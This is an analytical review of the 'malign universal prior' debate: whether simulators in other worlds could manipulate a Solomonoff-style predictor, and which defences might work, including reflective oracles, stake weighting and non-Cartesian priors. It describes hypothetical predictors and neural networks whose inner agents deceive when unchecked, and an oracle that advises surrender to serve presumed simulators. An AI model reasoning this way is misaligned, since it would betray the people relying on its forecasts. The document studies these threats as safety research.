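The entries for the simulators' decisions depend on their motives. Christiano thought that the competition over output rules was very one-sided, and that the larger uncertainty was whether advanced civilisations would want to try this at all. He argued that they could limit the resources required by deciding at random whether to go ahead. If they do so with a probability of 1 per cent, the resources they expect to use fall by a factor of 100, while the weight of their program falls by less than 7 bits.

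Cohen objected that a rational agent wouldn't behave this way. If a pair of shoes costs more than someone is willing to pay, she gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1 per cent, because the benefit shrinks along with the price. Christiano answered that influence doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. If the manipulating programs have r times the weight of the honest ones, they make up r/(1 + r) of the user's probability. Reducing r from 1,000 to 10 lowers their share from 99.9 per cent to about 91 per cent, so the simulators can cut the resources they expect to use by 99 per cent and lose only about 9 per cent of their influence.

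The answer works only if the simulators begin with a large advantage. If r starts at 1, the same lottery reduces their share from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is nearly exact. Whether the simulators can make the attempt without losing much of their share therefore depends on the difference in program length, which the two of them could not agree on.

Cohen also thought that simulators would be afraid to betray the user. If they believed that somebody was running their world because its output had matched some data so far, they would expect a false prediction to end the run and their lives. Christiano replied that a user can reason about the universal prior without running these programs, in which case a false prediction doesn't switch anything off. He admitted that this raises the harder question of whether the simulators' choices are connected closely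 enough with the user's reasoning to give them a motive.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth initially rejected Christiano's argument because he trusted the universal prior as a standard. He thought that if the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners would interfere, a reasonable person should take that possibility seriously too, and nobody would be manipulating her. Conversations at a conference on agent foundations changed his mind, and he explained why in April 2025.

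He now thinks the prior makes a mistake that simulators could exploit. People know that any forecaster of their world is part of it, so they would look for the source of its data in brains and instruments. The universal prior doesn't favor such places, because it treats its user as separate from the world. Under the prior, it is therefore surprising that the data come from inside a robot, and a world whose inhabitants deliberately supply data to decision-makers would explain this. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, also blames this Cartesian assumption.

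Wyeth compares the reasoning to an argument for the existence of God. Someone who believes her mind is separate from matter might think it unlikely that she would be a conscious being rather than a rock. She might conclude that a conscious creator with a personal interest in her made the world, and that she should find out what He wants. Wyeth used to think Occam's razor would protect Solomonoff induction from such reasoning. He now believes Solomonoff induction would give the argument more weight than people do.

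The mistake gives the simulators an opportunity, but Wyeth doubts that many of them could use it. Their world would need simple laws and starting conditions. Intelligent life would have to evolve there early, have computing power to spare, care a great deal about other worlds and perhaps coordinate with simulators elsewhere. It would have to evolve early because a pointer to a very late time may need too many bits. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* credits this point to Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations.

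The user's world must also be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will have to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately.

A few of these obstacles may be easier to overcome than Wyeth suggests. An output rule can depend on an event instead of a date, for example by printing nothing until a specified unusual sequence appears at a specified place. The simulators could then take as long as they liked to produce the sequence, and the program would not have to specify a late time.

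We can convert the five demands into bits by asking what fraction of simple worlds would meet each one. If each demand independently ruled out nine worlds in ten, the simulators would lose about 17 bits, and Xu's saving of 30 to 40 bits would exceed that loss. If each independently ruled out 999 worlds in a thousand, the loss would be about 50 bits, more than the saving. Nobody has evidence for either assumption over the other, since we know of only one world with intelligent life, and its inhabitants have not yet tried to influence the universal prior. Wyeth's guess that the prior is probably not malign in practice is reasonable given the long list of conditions, but the list does not justify much confidence in it.

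### Whether the threat fades

Wyeth argues that the threat fades because moments with short descriptions run out. This argument doesn't depend on which program is shorter at the start. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. A user who makes a forecast every second for 80 years makes about 2.5 billion forecasts, so at most one in 2,400 falls at such a moment. As she keeps observing, she should learn that nobody is interfering.

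Dai had anticipated part of this. He suggested that the simulators could stop each copy of the user's world soon after interfering with it, and use the computing power to start a new copy from her present, in which nothing unusual had happened. The copies' combined weight would then not fall as she made more observations.

Adding new copies of the manipulating programs can postpone their decline but not prevent it. The prior assigns their weights before any data arrives, so the weights add up to a fixed total, and new copies can only divide that total among more possible times for the first false prediction. The total weight of programs that make their first false prediction after step n must therefore approach zero as n grows, while an honest program that predicts every symbol correctly keeps all of its weight. The honest program eventually outweighs the manipulating ones, even if it started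 hundreds of bits behind.

The honest program may take a very long time to outweigh the manipulating ones. If the manipulating programs start with a 40-bit advantage, they must lose all but a trillionth of their weight before the honest program matches them, and simulators who are saving their influence for one decision have no reason to use it up before then. A moment can also have a short description because of what happens then. "The first time anyone uses the universal prior to make an irreversible decision" is short in English, and its description might also be fairly short for a civilisation that had studied the user's world. If the user makes that decision early, the honest program will outweigh the others too late to help her.

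## Whether simulators could predict a user they cannot compute

To steer a user, the simulators have to predict how she will use the universal prior. But a program generates their world, and no program can compute the prior. Nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that this leaves a gap in Christiano's argument.

If a user has the exact prior, her world contains something that no program can produce, so the simulators cannot simulate it. They can simulate only worlds whose users have approximations to the prior. Christiano and Xu describe simulators who search through worlds and run them, so Nostalgebraist takes the argument to be about users with approximations. But the simulators' behaviour affects the exact prior, and nobody has shown that it also affects the approximation a user has. Nostalgebraist concludes that the simulators cannot influence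 the practical approximations they can reason about, and cannot reason about the exact prior well enough to benefit from their influence on it.

### Simulations that contain their own simulators

Suppose the simulators run the world of a user who approximates the universal prior. Her method runs many programs, and what the simulators write can reach her only if one of those programs generates their world. Their simulation then contains a copy of their own world, which contains another simulation of the user, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the world around it, because the computer also has to process irrelevant galaxies and programs.

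Suppose a copy advances one step for every thousand steps of the world that contains it. The simulators want to see which of their actions the user's method will read, so that they can choose those actions to suit themselves. If the method reads what they do at step one billion, their copy doesn't show this until step one trillion, far too late for them to change what they did.

Nostalgebraist allows that the simulators might get ahead of their simulation by reasoning. They could guess where to write, since a method that has read from one place will probably read from it again. Deciding what to write is harder, because they would have to forecast events in the user's world long after the point their simulation had reached.

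One commenter replies that the user doesn't run whole worlds either. She reasons about what their inhabitants would do, and the simulators can reproduce quick reasoning without running a copy of themselves. A review below *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the term "metacosmology" for the study of which simple worlds produce intelligent life and what that life tends to do. Nobody could predict such worlds in detail, but a capable reasoner might estimate their overall statistics. The reviewer concedes that it is still unclear how to treat Solomonoff induction when it cannot exist in any of the worlds it can learn.

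Abstract reasoning only partly overcomes the slowdown. The simulators may be able to use it to work out what users generally want to know, but one wrong bit eliminates their program, so they still have to reproduce this user's history exactly.

### Approximations that leave the simulators out

Nostalgebraist also doubts that a practical approximation of the universal prior would give the simulators any weight. A method that has to answer in finite time must drop programs that take too long, and a sensible one would favour fast programs among the rest. The simulators' program is short but extremely slow, since it has to run a world until intelligent life evolves and then run other worlds inside it. A practical method would therefore systematically give programs like this one less weight than the universal prior does.

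A commenter agrees that the simulators' contribution would be exactly zero with our computing power, but expects it to reappear for a user with vastly more. Another argues that good methods need not prefer fast programs, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take a very long time to compute. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes a suggestion to reason instead about a prior that limits program length and running time, which keeps versions of the main guarantees. Whether simulators survive such limits depends on how generous the limits are. One commenter thinks Nostalgebraist is basically right but would call the scenario confused, because everything depends on how the user came to have an uncomputable prior, or on which approximation she has.

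### When a small error changes the answer

The main defence of the idealised argument is that theorists often study an ideal case first and correct its errors later. The simulators will approximate the prior as well as they can, so we can treat their approximation as exact for simplicity.

Nostalgebraist answers that some idealisations mislead about every real case, however close to the ideal. Applied mathematicians often study a problem that contains a small quantity ε by first setting ε to zero. The result is close to the answer for a tiny ε if the problem is a regular perturbation problem, but not if it is a singular one. For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has one solution when ε is zero, x = 1. When ε is 0.001 it has two, near 0.999 and −1,001, and the second moves further away as ε shrinks. Nostalgebraist's own example is the boundary layer, a thin region of air next to an aeroplane's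 wing that behaves differently from the rest. It makes up a tiny fraction of the air, but nobody can predict the forces on the wing without accounting for it.

Self-reference could make the problem in Christiano's argument singular. If the simulators had the exact prior, it would be the same prior they were trying to influence, so their reasoning would be circular from the start. If they have only an approximation, they have to reason about a user whose own approximation contains simulators with a coarser one, and so on. Nostalgebraist does not know whether this series converges.

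The answer depends on how errors grow or shrink between levels. If each level halves the error from the level below, an error ten levels down changes the top level by less than a thousandth of the error's original size. If each level doubles the error, an error of one part in a million grows to about one after twenty levels.

The commenter who defends the idealisation expects the errors to shrink, and points to chess programs. A program choosing a move has to account for an opponent who is anticipating its replies. It can limit this calculation by assuming that both sides move at random after a certain point, and it still plays quite well. Similar methods usually find equilibria in games where the players move simultaneously and the mutual prediction never ends. This is good evidence that self-reference alone doesn't ruin an approximation. But programmers can test a chess program by playing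 against it, whereas the simulators cannot test their forecasts of a user in another world.

### Influence without a copy of the user

Nostalgebraist suspects a more general difficulty. If one member of a collection understood a search through that collection well enough to steer it, the searcher could discard the other members and ask that one for the result. The same commenter offers the counterexample of a government that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One expert can guess which signals the officials will trust and where the other nine are weak, and so gain influence without building a second government. Someone objects that the other nine can do the same, but then the experts would just be competing, and some would still do better than others.

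In another commenter's example, several people receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. A skilled geometer who knows what kind of facts each person received doesn't need to model anyone's thoughts to work out who will succeed.

Simulators might manage something similar even with a user of the exact prior. One commenter imagines an ordinary computable world in which an app suddenly appears on someone's phone and gives the simplest continuation of any file. Until she opens the app, nothing she sees depends on its replies, so the simulators can run her world up to that point and obtain her data. They cannot compute the app's reply, but they can run her world onward once for each possible reply, or twice for a yes-or-no question. They then choose the reply whose result they prefer and write it where an output rule might read it.

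Later decisions are harder because her history then includes replies that no program can compute. The simulators can guess most of them, since the prior usually predicts well. If ten replies were evenly balanced, guessing them all would take about ten bits. But an honest program cannot compute the replies either, so it needs about as many bits, and the comparison hardly changes.

The simulators still cannot calculate how much weight their own programs have, or whether rvals' programs that give the opposite reply have more. They would have to act on estimates, as the experts do. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore seems stronger against simulators who know exactly what their influence will achieve than against simulators who are willing to gamble.

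### Oracles for programs that predict each other

There is also a way to make mutual prediction exact. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, begin with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, no pair of choices is stable, because the loser would always switch. The players also cannot predict each other by running each other's programs, because each program would have to run the other and neither would finish.

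A reflective oracle is a black box that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program could query an oracle about whether it will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

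Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once. An agent can use it to choose between actions 1 and 0, whose expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are u₁ and u₀. She asks the oracle whether a particular program prints 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The program prints 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. When several agents choose this way, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only her own choice. In matching pennies, each player plays heads half the time.

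No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some of these oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that eventually settles, though nobody can tell when it has. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all players access to the same oracle, so that they can reason about one another's strategies without an infinite regress. Because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, at least one series of approximations to a self-consistent predictor converges, but the approximations that simulators or users would have might not converge.

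### Whether a consistent forecast can carry a message

In Nostalgebraist's discussion, a commenter doubts that simulators could send a message through such an oracle. The existence theorem guarantees some consistent set of answers, but the simulators cannot control which one. The commenter compares the simulators' position to the grandfather paradox. If the inhabitants of a world can see its future and always do the opposite, the only consistent forecast is random, and a message that depended on the forecast in this way would be noise. If they always do what the oracle predicts, many forecasts are consistent and the theory does not select one.

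Another commenter replies that consistency can still rule out most possibilities. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, knowing which two provides 99 bits of information. The first commenter accepts that an equilibrium can narrow down what people do even when each person's choice depends on everyone else's. But they want a mathematical model before going further, and expect such an unrealistic situation to be hard to model.

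Noise arises when somebody wants the forecast to be wrong, as the losing player does in matching pennies. The simulators want the user's forecast to match what they write, so they have no reason to produce noise unless the user or their rivals resist. However, Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. If manipulation succeeds in one equilibrium and fails in another, we cannot infer which to expect from the existence of reflective oracles.

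### Predictors that include their own users

The ordinary universal prior has trouble with worlds that respond to its forecasts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a sequence, due to Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it. The odd-numbered symbols depend on the prior's own forecasts, in such a way that the prior never becomes reliably confident of the repetition. (A rescaled version of the prior does learn it.)

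Kusum gives every program access to one reflective oracle and weights the resulting hypotheses by 2^(−K), as before. The hypotheses include the predictor built from this mixture and any process that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum proves that the predictor learns every computable rule that governs only some of the symbols, whatever produces the others. The squared errors on the governed symbols add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) times the length of the rule in bits plus a constant. Like the ordinary bound on total error, this bound doesn't rule out an error when accuracy matters most.

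*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-inclusion to agents who act. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might follow. One player's best response may be missing from the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list, and so on. A Bayesian player whose list omits her opponent's actual strategy has no guarantee of learning to predict him.

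One proposed solution is the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over programs that can query it. Such a self-consistent predictor provably exists. Agents who use it can therefore include themselves in the worlds they consider possible, and their forecasts of one another become accurate in the long run. Each agent predicts her own actions as well as her observations.

The construction requires an uncomputable oracle and a single prior shared by all the agents. Each agent can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, whereas the inductor leaves those programs out.

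The existence proof shows that a user of a universal predictor and others who reason about her with the same predictor can exist in one coherent world, so self-reference does not make Christiano's scenario contradictory. But this predictor is not the ordinary universal prior, and nobody in a computable world could run it. The proof also doesn't establish whether programs with simulators outweigh honest ones. Each hypothesis must still output the agent's own history of actions and observations, so the simulators could try to make that history easy to read from their world.

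Self-prediction does not remove dogmatic beliefs either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic strategies, however bad, some set of beliefs makes each strategy look best to the agent who follows it, and nothing she observes contradicts those beliefs. An agent could therefore keep believing in a threat she never tests, even if all the agents predict each other perfectly.

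### Why simulators would deceive reasoners like themselves

If simulators and users are all reasoners in computable worlds trying to work out where they are, the simulators could be manipulated too. Nostalgebraist asks why they would spend resources on a practice that makes everyone's reasoning less reliable, including their own. The usual version of the argument avoids this question by assuming an innocent user who, unlike the simulators, has an uncomputable prior. A lone manipulator might also gain nothing, because a user who considers only what simulators generally do, without inspecting particular worlds, won't notice the exception.

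One commenter answers that some agents may be more naive than others and might use an approximation to the prior without asking whether the worlds it favours contain manipulators. Whole worlds of powerful agents could make this mistake. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu adds that simulators who took over a user's world could use it to influence the prior again, and so take over more worlds. He thinks this effect could be quite strong or nonexistent.

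Nostalgebraist and the commenter come to agree that perhaps nobody manipulates the prior, but for different reasons. The commenter thinks sensible agents would know the danger and avoid using the prior unfiltered. Nostalgebraist thinks the agents might all use it safely, because an agent who decided to manipulate others could expect everyone who reasons like her to manipulate her too.

Xu suggested that if everyone refused to use the prior, the simulators would have no motive to interfere with it. A small game with invented payoffs shows why this refusal might not last. Suppose that a user gains 5 by relying on an honest prior, loses 20 by relying on a manipulated one, and gets 0 by refusing. If the simulators interfere, they lose 1, but they gain 10 if she relies on the prior. If she always refuses, they have no reason to interfere. But if they never interfere, she should rely on the prior,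 and then they should interfere.

As in matching pennies, only random choices are stable. She relies on the prior 10 per cent of the time, which makes interference worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the simulators. The simulators interfere 20 per cent of the time, which makes relying on the prior worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 to her. Her caution reduces the manipulation but doesn't end it, and on average she gains nothing from having the prior. If the simulators had to give up more than the 10 that interference could bring, they would never attempt it, and she could always rely on the prior.

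## Whether giving up the prior removes the exposure

A user who worries about simulators could avoid using the universal prior. Some people who take Christiano's argument seriously think this would not protect her, because they do not think the prior creates the danger. Anyone who reasons well enough about her place in the world might come to believe that she is in a simulation, and then do what she thinks the simulators want.

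In 2016, a reader of Christiano's post objected that it made the problem look too exotic. Any realistic AI system is much smaller than the world, so it cannot predict the world by running a copy of it. It has to reason in general terms, including about what kinds of world contain a reasoner in its position. The reader imagined an alien superintelligence, Mu, with strong reasons to simulate this system. Given good evidence of this, both the system and a fairly rational person in its position should conclude, without calculating the length of a program, that they are probably in one of Mu's simulations.

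Mu influences only someone who considers the possibility of simulators, whereas a manipulating program has its weight whether or not the user thinks about them. Another participant therefore asked why a system could not ignore Mu. This is difficult because the system's designers would have to define exactly which hypotheses to ignore. A rule against every world in which computers run smaller worlds would exclude our own, which has video games and climate models. The rule would have to exclude only worlds where the reasoner herself is inside the computer, and nobody knows how to write that down. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, calls the result an "atheist prior" and thinks it might be very hard to build.

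### Three conditions for exposure

Kosoy develops this view in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu suggests the problem comes partly from the prior's unintuitive measure of simplicity, but Kosoy thinks any reasoner is exposed if it favours simple explanations, has a Cartesian standpoint and can reason well enough to estimate what simulators would want.

Her illustration is a story about a very intelligent being who wakes without memories inside a chalk circle. Seven wizards have summoned her to save their world from monsters, and their spell makes her want to help whoever summoned her. She soon understands the world well enough to save it. But she keeps asking why she is the summoned being, when she might have been a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea, and the laws of the world do not explain this.

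She finds an answer by working out which simple worlds produce intelligent life and what that life tends to do. Many civilisations would want to simulate a world like hers from her point of view, because she has the important decision to make. The simulation hypothesis explains why she is at the centre of events, though it doesn't explain the laws of her world any better. She concludes that the simulators are her real summoners, and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

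Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the wizards' world contains ten billion observers. A hypothesis that describes only the world needs about 33 more bits to specify which of them the summoned being is. A hypothesis that includes simulators does not need those bits if the simulators copy only her point of view, but it does need bits to describe the simulators. If that description takes 20 bits, the simulator hypothesis is favored by about 9,500 to one, and if it takes 40 bits, the odds are about 110 to one against it. As in the dispute between Christiano and Cohen, the answer depends on a number that nobody can measure.

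Kosoy concludes that switching to a different prior that favours simple explanations would still leave a reasoner exposed, even if the new prior also penalised slow programs. She also does not want to rely on the reasoner being too weak to work out what simulators want, because that protection disappears as the reasoner improves. She thinks a robust defence probably has to remove the Cartesian standpoint, which she aims to do with her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism.

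Simulators would also have to anticipate whichever method replaced the universal prior, using less computing power than that method uses. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expects such differences in computing power to be common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

### Whether people meet the conditions

People favour simple explanations, but it is less clear whether they are Cartesian. Kosoy suggests that an agent with a Cartesian standpoint can learn to think of itself as part of the world by adopting a hypothesis that contains a reasoner with that same standpoint. The inner reasoner has to be simpler than the whole agent, so the method is inefficient, and people may use it only for subjects that require it. She wonders whether this is why science took so long to develop and why people resisted the discovery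 that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. She offers this as an unfinished idea, and the slow growth of science has many other possible explanations.

Nobody yet meets the condition about reasoning power. It requires knowledge of metacosmology, the study of the life that other simple worlds produce, which Kosoy describes as a hypothetical field. She expects the risk from a superintelligent system to depend on how much metacosmology the system knows.

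A commenter on Kosoy's review asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology long enough. The commenter argued that if so, perhaps she is on the simulators' side, and if not, other intelligent reasoners should be able to resist the story too. Kosoy answered that the story seems unconvincing only because we don't know any metacosmology. She asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the exact values of some physical constants, because simulators preferred worlds with those values, and that no other explanation existed.

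That would be good evidence of a simulation, but a surprising physical constant is evidence for everybody, whereas the summoned being's evidence is her own unusual position. Kosoy accepts that a milkmaid in the same world would have much less reason to believe in the simulation, since simulators have little reason to copy a milkmaid. An AI system and the person who relies on its advice could therefore reason equally well from the same facts and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation, because their positions differ.

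### Doubting the whole argument

The same commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind. Even if everything within the argument pointed to a simulation, a sensible person would still wonder whether she should be thinking in these terms at all. The commenter was also confident that no theory about simulators would give anyone a motive to stab their own family. Kosoy replied that it might if, according to the theory, stabbing them would send everyone to heaven and refusing would send everyone to hell. Surgeons cut people open for their own good, and some people have done strange things because they believed in divine rewards. The commenter thought such people usually had more direct motives, such as hearing a voice or wanting to fit in.

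Doubt protects a person against modest threats. Suppose she gives the reasoning a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and that if it is sound, she is almost certainly in a simulation. Obeying the simulators would mean a loss of 10, and they would punish disobedience with a loss of 100. Her expected loss from disobeying is then about 5, so she ignores the threat. If the punishment is a loss of 1,000, her expected loss is about 50, so she obeys. Doubt about what the simulators want can also protect her, because the threats cancel if the simulators seem as likely to punish obedience as disobedience.

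The commenter suggested designing AI systems to act on a similar doubt. When a plan seemed good in some respects and terrible in others, the system would look for another plan or ask its supervisor. Kosoy compared this to setting a threshold of confidence. A system that stops for every small conflict will never do anything. But if its designers let it tolerate some conflict, the simulation hypotheses will dominate, because from a Cartesian standpoint they explain so many bits that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained. Another commenter estimated that such methods would fail once the true hypothesis was more than about 30 bits behind. The true hypothesis would then have about a billionth of the leading hypothesis's weight, and the system would have to reconsider plans that looked terrible only under hypotheses that improbable.

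Kosoy's reply is convincing for a system that has already accepted the weights its prior gives to the hypotheses, but the commenter doubts whether those weights mean anything. A person can have this doubt without expressing it as odds between two descriptions of the world, and it can lead her to change how she assigns probabilities, which a system with a fixed prior cannot do. The commenter asked why a system clever enough to discover the argument for simulators could not also discover a theory that defeats it, and guessed that Kosoy would say the system cannot change its prior. If so, the system's rigid reasoning is part of the problem.

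### An argument from cheap simulations

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, leaves program lengths out almost entirely. He imagines that humanity must either fight neighbouring aliens or give up territory. People ask a superintelligent predictor how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later, under each option. On ordinary grounds, war looks better, because humanity would win and the aliens' demands are unjust.

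But the predictor reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take little compute, and that some civilisation could run millions of them for each real crisis. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably want humanity to give in. They can encourage this by showing the predictor a President who is satisfied if humanity gives in and dissatisfied if it fights. The predictor therefore forecasts that the President will approve of giving in.

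We can calculate how many simulations this takes. Suppose there are r simulations for each real crisis, and that the predictor considers itself equally likely to be in any of them or in the real one. Suppose too that a real President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2, while simulated Presidents always approve of giving in and never of war. The forecasts are then

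approval of war: 0.9/(1 + r)

approval of giving in: (0.2 + r)/(1 + r).

Giving in looks better once r exceeds 0.7, so eight simulations for every ten real crises would be enough. Matolcsi is thinking of millions for each real crisis.

The predictor cannot check whether anyone has simulated its exact situation, so it has to estimate how often civilisations simulate crises of this general kind. An ideal reasoner, which could examine every possible world, would count only the simulations that reproduced its whole history. If there were none, it would know it was not in a simulation. A limited reasoner may therefore be easier to mislead in this respect than an ideal one.

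In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer whose planet goes to the aliens complains that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence a predictor. The predictor agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but thinks that only his one sentence does. The predictor's view is the most extreme form of the Cartesian standpoint. Matolcsi argues that correcting it would not be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources relative to the value of influencing a whole universe's future. He mainly blames asking for probabilities without considering how much depends on the decision in each case.

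His point weakens the hope that a predictor would be safe once it accepted that other people exist. But it does not refute Kosoy's claim about the Cartesian standpoint, because he still treats each copy of a situation as a place where the reasoner might be. Counting copies would not necessarily make someone more confident of a simulation if she asked only what the world contains, and not which observer she was.

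Matolcsi applies the argument to himself. He assumes that simulators spend about as much computing power on small simulations of one person as on simulations of the whole Earth, and that they are especially interested in how people think about simulations. Suppose people on a simulated Earth spend a millionth of their time thinking about simulations, while people in small simulations spend a hundredth. If equal computing power produces equal amounts of experience, someone thinking about simulations is 10,000 times as likely to be in a small simulation as on a simulated Earth. Matolcsi concludes that he was probably in a small simulation while writing, although he puts the probability below one half when he is relaxing on a beach.

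He even thought he had a decent chance of seeing a message of thanks in the sky before the simulation ended. But he would refuse to bet on seeing it, because money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end. He also supposed that the simulators would return one version of him to a larger simulation, so the fact that people can read his post isn't evidence against his theory.

The universal prior comes up again if the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many real crises and infinitely many simulated ones, in which case the ratio r is undefined. One common solution gives less weight to universes with longer descriptions, and likewise to moments within each universe. Matolcsi regards this as the universal prior in another form. He likes the rule for universes but finds the rule for moments "very wacky". A friend who accepts the rule for moments once told him that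 creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, because a conspicuous event makes the moments near it easier to describe and so gives them more weight.

Matolcsi calls the universal prior "not particularly load-bearing". That is true if a finite count of moments makes sense. In an infinite universe, his argument still needs a way to weight moments, and whether simulated moments outweigh real ones depends on the weighting we choose. Giving up the universal prior does not settle this, and being able to run simulations with few resources is not enough to settle it either.

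### How far this affects practical reasoners

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions that Christiano had applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, computer models that learn by adjusting many internal settings. Training a network implicitly uses a prior, because some patterns are easier for it to learn than others. Christiano worried in 2020 that this prior would be worse than the one a thoughtful agent would choose. Such an agent could concentrate on worlds that explain why she exists and in which her choices matter, which a random program does not do. The network might then predict the data best by including an agent with the better prior.

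For example, suppose the shortest direct description of some data takes 2,000 bits. If specifying an agent takes 500 bits, and describing the data given her expectations takes another 1,200, the description that includes her is 300 bits shorter. The agent may have goals of her own, and she may stop predicting honestly when nobody can check her. Christiano thought it unclear how serious this problem would be in practice, and at the time he hoped to solve it by giving the system a better prior.

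Kosoy agrees that neural networks could be exposed. A commenter on a different review of Xu's essay thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, although someone who only estimates features of the universal prior could have it too. The commenter argues that a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much cleverer than itself is using its resources badly, because it could have used them to become cleverer. Kosoy replies that the system only reasons about the simulators and doesn't run them, which need not waste anything. The commenter accepts that this is less pathological, but still thinks it is a poor way to learn about the world, and that it would be better to learn directly what the simulators had learned.

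In a 2022 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner concludes that the universal prior is malign but that this is "not a big deal". He had expected the prior to be fairly harmless, but changed his mind after estimating the lengths of the programs. Someone who receives ten million bits a second for 80 years collects more than 10^16 bits of data. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so a program listing their states would be far longer than the data. As Xu also suggested, a short honest program would have to simulate the whole universe instead, and then pick that person out from everyone with a similar body and different memories.

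Simulators need to distinguish her only from other people who consult the universal prior. If she is the only one in her universe who does, this is easy and the simulators win. If everyone like her consults it, the simulators lose this advantage, unless she stands out in some other way, such as by being the first to use the prior for a crucial decision.

Steiner thinks this matters little because nobody has the exact prior. A network of fixed size cannot represent a world it has no room to simulate. If agents do arise inside a trained network, they will arise because they are useful for the task, not because the network simulated a world until life evolved. He also doubts that abstract reasoning could replace the simulation. Simple laws do not imply simple desires, as our own world shows, and it is usually unclear how one forecast would affect what simulators want in the long run. There may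 be exceptions. A user who built a bomb that would destroy her universe if the forecast was 1 could guess that most simulators would prefer a 0.

Kosoy's argument requires only general statistics about simulators, just as an insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But insurers base their estimates on records of millions of lives, and metacosmology has only a single example to work from.

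A rough estimate could still determine the forecast of a predictor that is nearly certain it is in a simulation. If 51 per cent of simulators would reward giving in and 49 per cent would reward war, Matolcsi's predictor will forecast slightly more approval for giving in, whatever would happen in a real war. If it thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that it is in a simulation, the same two-point difference shifts the comparison by a tenth of a percentage point, and the forecast depends on the ordinary reasons for war.

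## Whether a better decision rule makes the exposure harmless

A user who cannot rule out being in a simulation might still keep that possibility from controlling her choice. She could give little weight to situations where little depends on her, or decide in advance how to respond to simulators so that they have nothing to gain from her.

### Weighing situations by what is at stake

Matolcsi's oracle, a superintelligent predictor, advised humanity to yield to the aliens because it expected simulators to show it a satisfied President. Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking the oracle how likely the President was to approve. People cared about what would happen to their part of the universe, and a small simulation contains very little of it.

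Suppose the oracle gives a probability of 0.99 to being in a simulation, where the President approves only of yielding, and 0.01 to being in the real world, where the President approves only of fighting. It then forecasts a 99 per cent chance of approval for yielding and 1 per cent for fighting. Suppose also that yielding is worth 1 in the simulation, fighting is worth 1,000,000 in the real world, and the wrong choice is worth nothing in either. The expected values are

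fighting: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

yielding: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

Humanity should fight, even though the forecast odds are 99 to one in favour of yielding. This is stake weighting, which weights each possible situation by both its probability and how much the decision matters there.

If there are r simulations for each real crisis, fighting is better whenever the real stakes are more than r times the stakes in one simulation. Here r is 99 and the real stakes are a million times larger, so fighting is much better. With a million simulations for each real crisis, the two options would be equally good. Matolcsi imagines millions of simulations, but he also expects the real stakes to be enormous, since people who kept the disputed planets could run millions of simulations on them.

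The reader who imagined the alien superintelligence Mu had made a similar point in 2016. If a choice affects utility much less inside a simulation than outside it, the ordinary hypotheses will determine the choice even if they are less probable.

Stake weighting can therefore offset low probability, but only up to a limit. Stakes a million times larger help the honest programs about as much as making them 20 bits shorter. If the manipulating programs had an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, the saving Xu guessed, the real stakes would have to be about a billion to a trillion times larger to cancel it.

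Stake weighting also depends on what the user values, and helps only if she cares how much of the world her choice affects, including parts she will never observe. AIXI already maximises an expected value, but that value depends only on the rewards it receives. Simulators can supply those rewards as easily as the real world can, and a simulated reward of 1 counts as much as a real one.

### Simulators who can pay

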